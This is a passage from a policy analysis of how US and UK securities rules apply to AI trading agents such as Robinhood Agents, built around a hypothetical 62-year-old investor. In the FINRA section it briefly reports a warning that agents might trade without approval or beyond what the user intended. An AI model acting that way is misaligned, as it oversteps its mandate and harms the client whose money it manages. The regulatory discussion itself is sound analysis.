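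The argument is weaker for Robinhood Agents, an in-app version that the company announced in September. Robinhood provides the chat window, chooses which AI models customers can use, and offers one OpenAI model free until the end of the year. By default, the customer has to approve each trade. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the app shows her a specific trade and asks her to approve it, which looks very much like a call to action. If the agent chose the trade based on her goals and finances, the request resembles the NASD's second example.

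Turning approvals off doesn't clearly help Robinhood. An agent that picks and carries out trades is managing a portfolio, and the SEC said in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over an account generally falls under the Investment Advisers Act. Robinhood could reply that the customer sets the strategy and the agent only follows it, which is convincing for the $100 instruction but much less so for "look after my savings".

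Robinhood's *Cortex Assistant Disclosure* states that the company's AI assistant gives no recommendations. A regulator would look at what the assistant actually tells customers.

#### The developer and the customer

A different test applies to the agent's developer. The Advisers Act covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities. SEC staff have long read this broadly. The fee doesn't have to be a separate charge for advice, and advice doesn't have to be the main business, as long as the business gives specific advice more than rarely. The developer of a general-purpose model that answers investment questions every day for paying subscribers might well meet this test.

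The Act excludes genuine publishers, and in 1985 the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covered newsletters offering impersonal advice to general readers. A developer could hardly rely on it for an agent that reads the 62-year-old's balances and buys shares for her. The developer would have a better defence in arguing that it sells a general tool, like a spreadsheet, and that she decides what to do with it. No clear American ruling settles the point.

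The customer owes nobody a duty when she manages her own money, and only she is certain to know about the $150,000. Robinhood's terms therefore leave the customer, whom suitability law was designed to protect, to check suitability herself.

### Advice that builds up over a conversation

These tests are hard to apply to a chat. Suppose the 62-year-old asks what an index fund is, then mentions her age and savings. She asks what people like her usually do, and the chatbot replies that many hold about 60% in stocks. She asks which fund is cheapest, and it names one. The chatbot never tells her to buy anything, but its replies together amount to a personal suggestion to put $120,000 in a particular fund.

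In *Between the Lines*, Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) at the asset manager BlackRock tested whether language models could detect such advice. They used a model to write conversations that varied in the user's knowledge, the type of investment and the assistant's caution. Some conversations moved closer to an explicit recommendation with each turn, while others spread the advice out so that no single message would trigger an alarm. A second model labelled each conversation as advice or not, and the researchers then asked several models to classify the same conversations.

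The models were substantially worse at detecting the spread-out advice, even when the researchers gave them tailored examples. The answers used to score them also came from a language model rather than a lawyer or a regulator, so a detector could match those answers and still be wrong about the law. But the result suggests that a firm shouldn't wait for a detector to flag a conversation as advice before applying its client limits. It would be safer to check the limit whenever the system discusses a specific investment or places an order, whether or not the conversation legally counts as advice.

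### From robo-advisers to agents

Regulators have mostly responded to automated advice by applying existing duties to the firm that offers it. FINRA's March 2016 report on digital advice described good practice and set no new rules. FINRA expected firms to understand and test their algorithms, and to assess both a client's willingness to take risk and her capacity to bear losses. The report distinguished willingness from capacity more clearly than FINRA's 2012 suitability guidance did.

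SEC staff issued guidance for robo-advisers in February 2017. Those that register as investment advisers owe the same fiduciary duty as human advisers, so the staff suggested that they ask enough questions and flag inconsistent answers. The staff also considered clients who reject the recommended portfolio and choose another. If a robo-adviser recommends 40% in stocks to the 62-year-old and she picks 100%, a pop-up could warn her that her choice doesn't match her profile.

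In May 2024 ESMA took the same approach to newer AI. It holds a firm's management responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, including tools such as ChatGPT that staff use without their managers' knowledge. But all this guidance is written for software that a regulated firm or its staff chose. It doesn't cover who is responsible when a client uses software she chose herself.

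In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive data analytics, according to Crenshaw (2025), then an SEC commissioner. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule might have covered an app designed to encourage trading, but it addressed whose interests the technology served rather than whether an investment suited the client.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists AI agents as a new risk area. FINRA warned that agents might act without approval or go beyond what the user intended (The Decoder, *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*). It suggested that brokers track what agents do and decide where people need to oversee them. In January 2026, FINRA was still inviting firms to explain how they use agents (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026).

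### The House letter and the SEC

In a June 2026 letter, seven House Democrats asked the SEC to explain who is responsible for agentic trading (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Their 13 questions included whether using an outside agent changes a broker's duties under Regulation Best Interest, when a developer would have to register, and whether agents must act in the user's best interest. The lawmakers also warned that a model might not understand a client's finances, risk tolerance, time horizon or cash needs.

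The letter included a question about whether the SEC had required guardrails such as funding limits, position limits and caps on order size. These would reduce many kinds of damage, but because they are general, they wouldn't be suited to the 62-year-old. An agent limited to 10% of the account in any one stock could still put all $200,000 into ten stocks.

Another question concerned herding, in which many agents make the same trade at once. Client limits could make this worse. If the 62-year-old starts with $100,000 in stocks and they fall by 30%, her new ceiling is $40,000, so an agent that follows it has to sell $30,000 of stocks in a falling market. With 100,000 clients in the same position, agents would sell $3 billion. Automatic selling of this kind contributed to the American stock market crash of October 1987. Starting well below the ceiling would reduce the forced sales, and the operator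 of a widely used agent should probably test what would happen if all its clients hit their limits together.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has given a partial answer in other remarks. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps* quotes him as saying that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He added that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. Robinhood would naturally be considered the firm that deploys Robinhood Agents. But a customer who uses an outside agent arguably deploys it herself, in which case Atkins's principle would not make any firm responsible for the outcomes.

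The SEC's autumn statements did little to close that gap. Its examination priorities for fiscal 2027 cover the ordinary checks on advice, but examiners can apply those checks only where a firm has given advice. *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) reports on nine questions that DeepVest, a vendor, wants advisers to ask suppliers of AI tools. The list may be useful, but it is one company's reading of federal directives rather than an SEC position.

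### The Mills Review

Britain has looked at the problem more systematically. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. The examples in the table apply them to the 62-year-old.

| Her role | What the AI does |
| --- | --- |
| Operator | Explains bond funds when she asks |
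| Collaborator | Works out with her how much cash she will need |
| Consultant | Compares funds and recommends one, but she decides |
| Approver | Prepares an order for her to authorise |
| Observer | Trades within agreed limits while she watches the results |

The role name "consultant" is confusing because the AI does the consulting. Mills finds that Britain's main conduct rules work well for the first three roles but less well for the last two, partly because consenting once may not be enough when an agent keeps acting for years. With Robinhood's in-app agent, the customer starts as an approver and can become an observer by changing a setting.

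It becomes unclear at an earlier stage whether regulation applies. In Britain, a firm needs FCA authorisation to carry on certain activities as a business, including personal investment advice. A general-purpose chatbot can influence the 62-year-old's choice of fund without clearly carrying on any of these activities. Regulated firms complained to the review that they can't offer similar personal help without taking on the full regulatory duties.

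In a survey for the review, only 40% of respondents knew that they would have no formal route to compensation if financial advice from a general-purpose AI service went wrong. The other 60% includes both people who didn't know and people who wrongly believed they were protected.

Willingness to use an AI fell as it became more independent, from 36% for one that only assists to 30% for one that acts with permission and 20% for one that is fully autonomous. Those figures probably overstate how many people would soon hand over their savings, since agreeing to an idea in a survey doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. But clear protection if something goes wrong, chosen by 32%, was among the safeguards most likely to make people more willing, so stronger duties might increase the use of AI advice rather than reduce it.

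In a recommendation that bears directly on client limits, Mills said the FCA should review general-purpose AI tools outside its boundary within three to six months, by January 2027 at the latest. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave the boundary as it is. This is a proposal for the FCA to consider, and the Treasury would have to make any change to the boundary.

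Mills also wants the FCA to develop a framework for agents that act on consumers' behalf. Each agent would need to be linked to an identified customer and have a mandate that others can verify, including its scope, its limits and how the customer can revoke it. He would prefer to build these standards into Open Finance, a British project for sharing financial data, although he admits that agents could become widespread before this is done.

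A mandate of this kind would be a good place to store the 62-year-old's limit, because every firm that handled her orders could check it. But a mandate records what she has allowed, which may not suit her. If she authorises an agent to invest all $200,000 in stocks, the mandate could be valid and the portfolio still unsuitable.

### Existing duties or new ones

The case for relying on existing duties is strongest where a regulated firm offers the agent. The tests for a recommendation and for investment advice depend on what a firm does, so they can cover a chatbot without new legislation. FINRA and the SEC could settle much of the uncertainty about in-app agents by publishing examples, as the NASD did for websites. Mills reports that respondents in Britain wanted to know how current rules apply rather than replace them, though many were firms with an interest in avoiding new rules.

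New rules could also become outdated quickly. Robinhood first let outside agents trade only shares, then announced its own in-app agents about four months later. If regulators made it too hard for brokers to connect agents officially, some customers might return to the unofficial connections people used before. An agent connected that way might have access to all of a customer's savings.

Existing duties work less well for outside agents because the product splits an adviser's job between two companies. The client may tell the developer's model about the $150,000, but the model has no control over her brokerage account. The broker can stop an order but may never learn about her need. Each company can plausibly say the other is better placed to protect her.

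The recommendation test may even discourage a broker from asking about a customer's circumstances. If Robinhood asked the 62-year-old when she would need her money and shaped her agent's trades around the answer, it would look more like an adviser than if it had asked nothing. Regulators could remove that disincentive by stating that a broker doesn't make a recommendation merely by enforcing a loss limit based on the customer's own figures.

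Regulators could go further and require brokers to ask each client, before she funds an agentic account, how much of her savings she can't afford to lose, and to cap her total deposits accordingly. This would involve much less than a full suitability assessment, and the broker wouldn't have to evaluate an AI model it doesn't control. The client could get round the cap by giving a false figure, as some British investors can with the 10% declaration, or by using several brokers.

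The client could still raise the cap by changing the figure, and the broker would not have to judge her reasons. This is a reply to the libertarian objection that the law shouldn't stop her from putting all her savings into one share through an agent when she can already do so by herself. The question would mainly protect people who hadn't thought about the money they need before handing it to an agent that can trade while they sleep.
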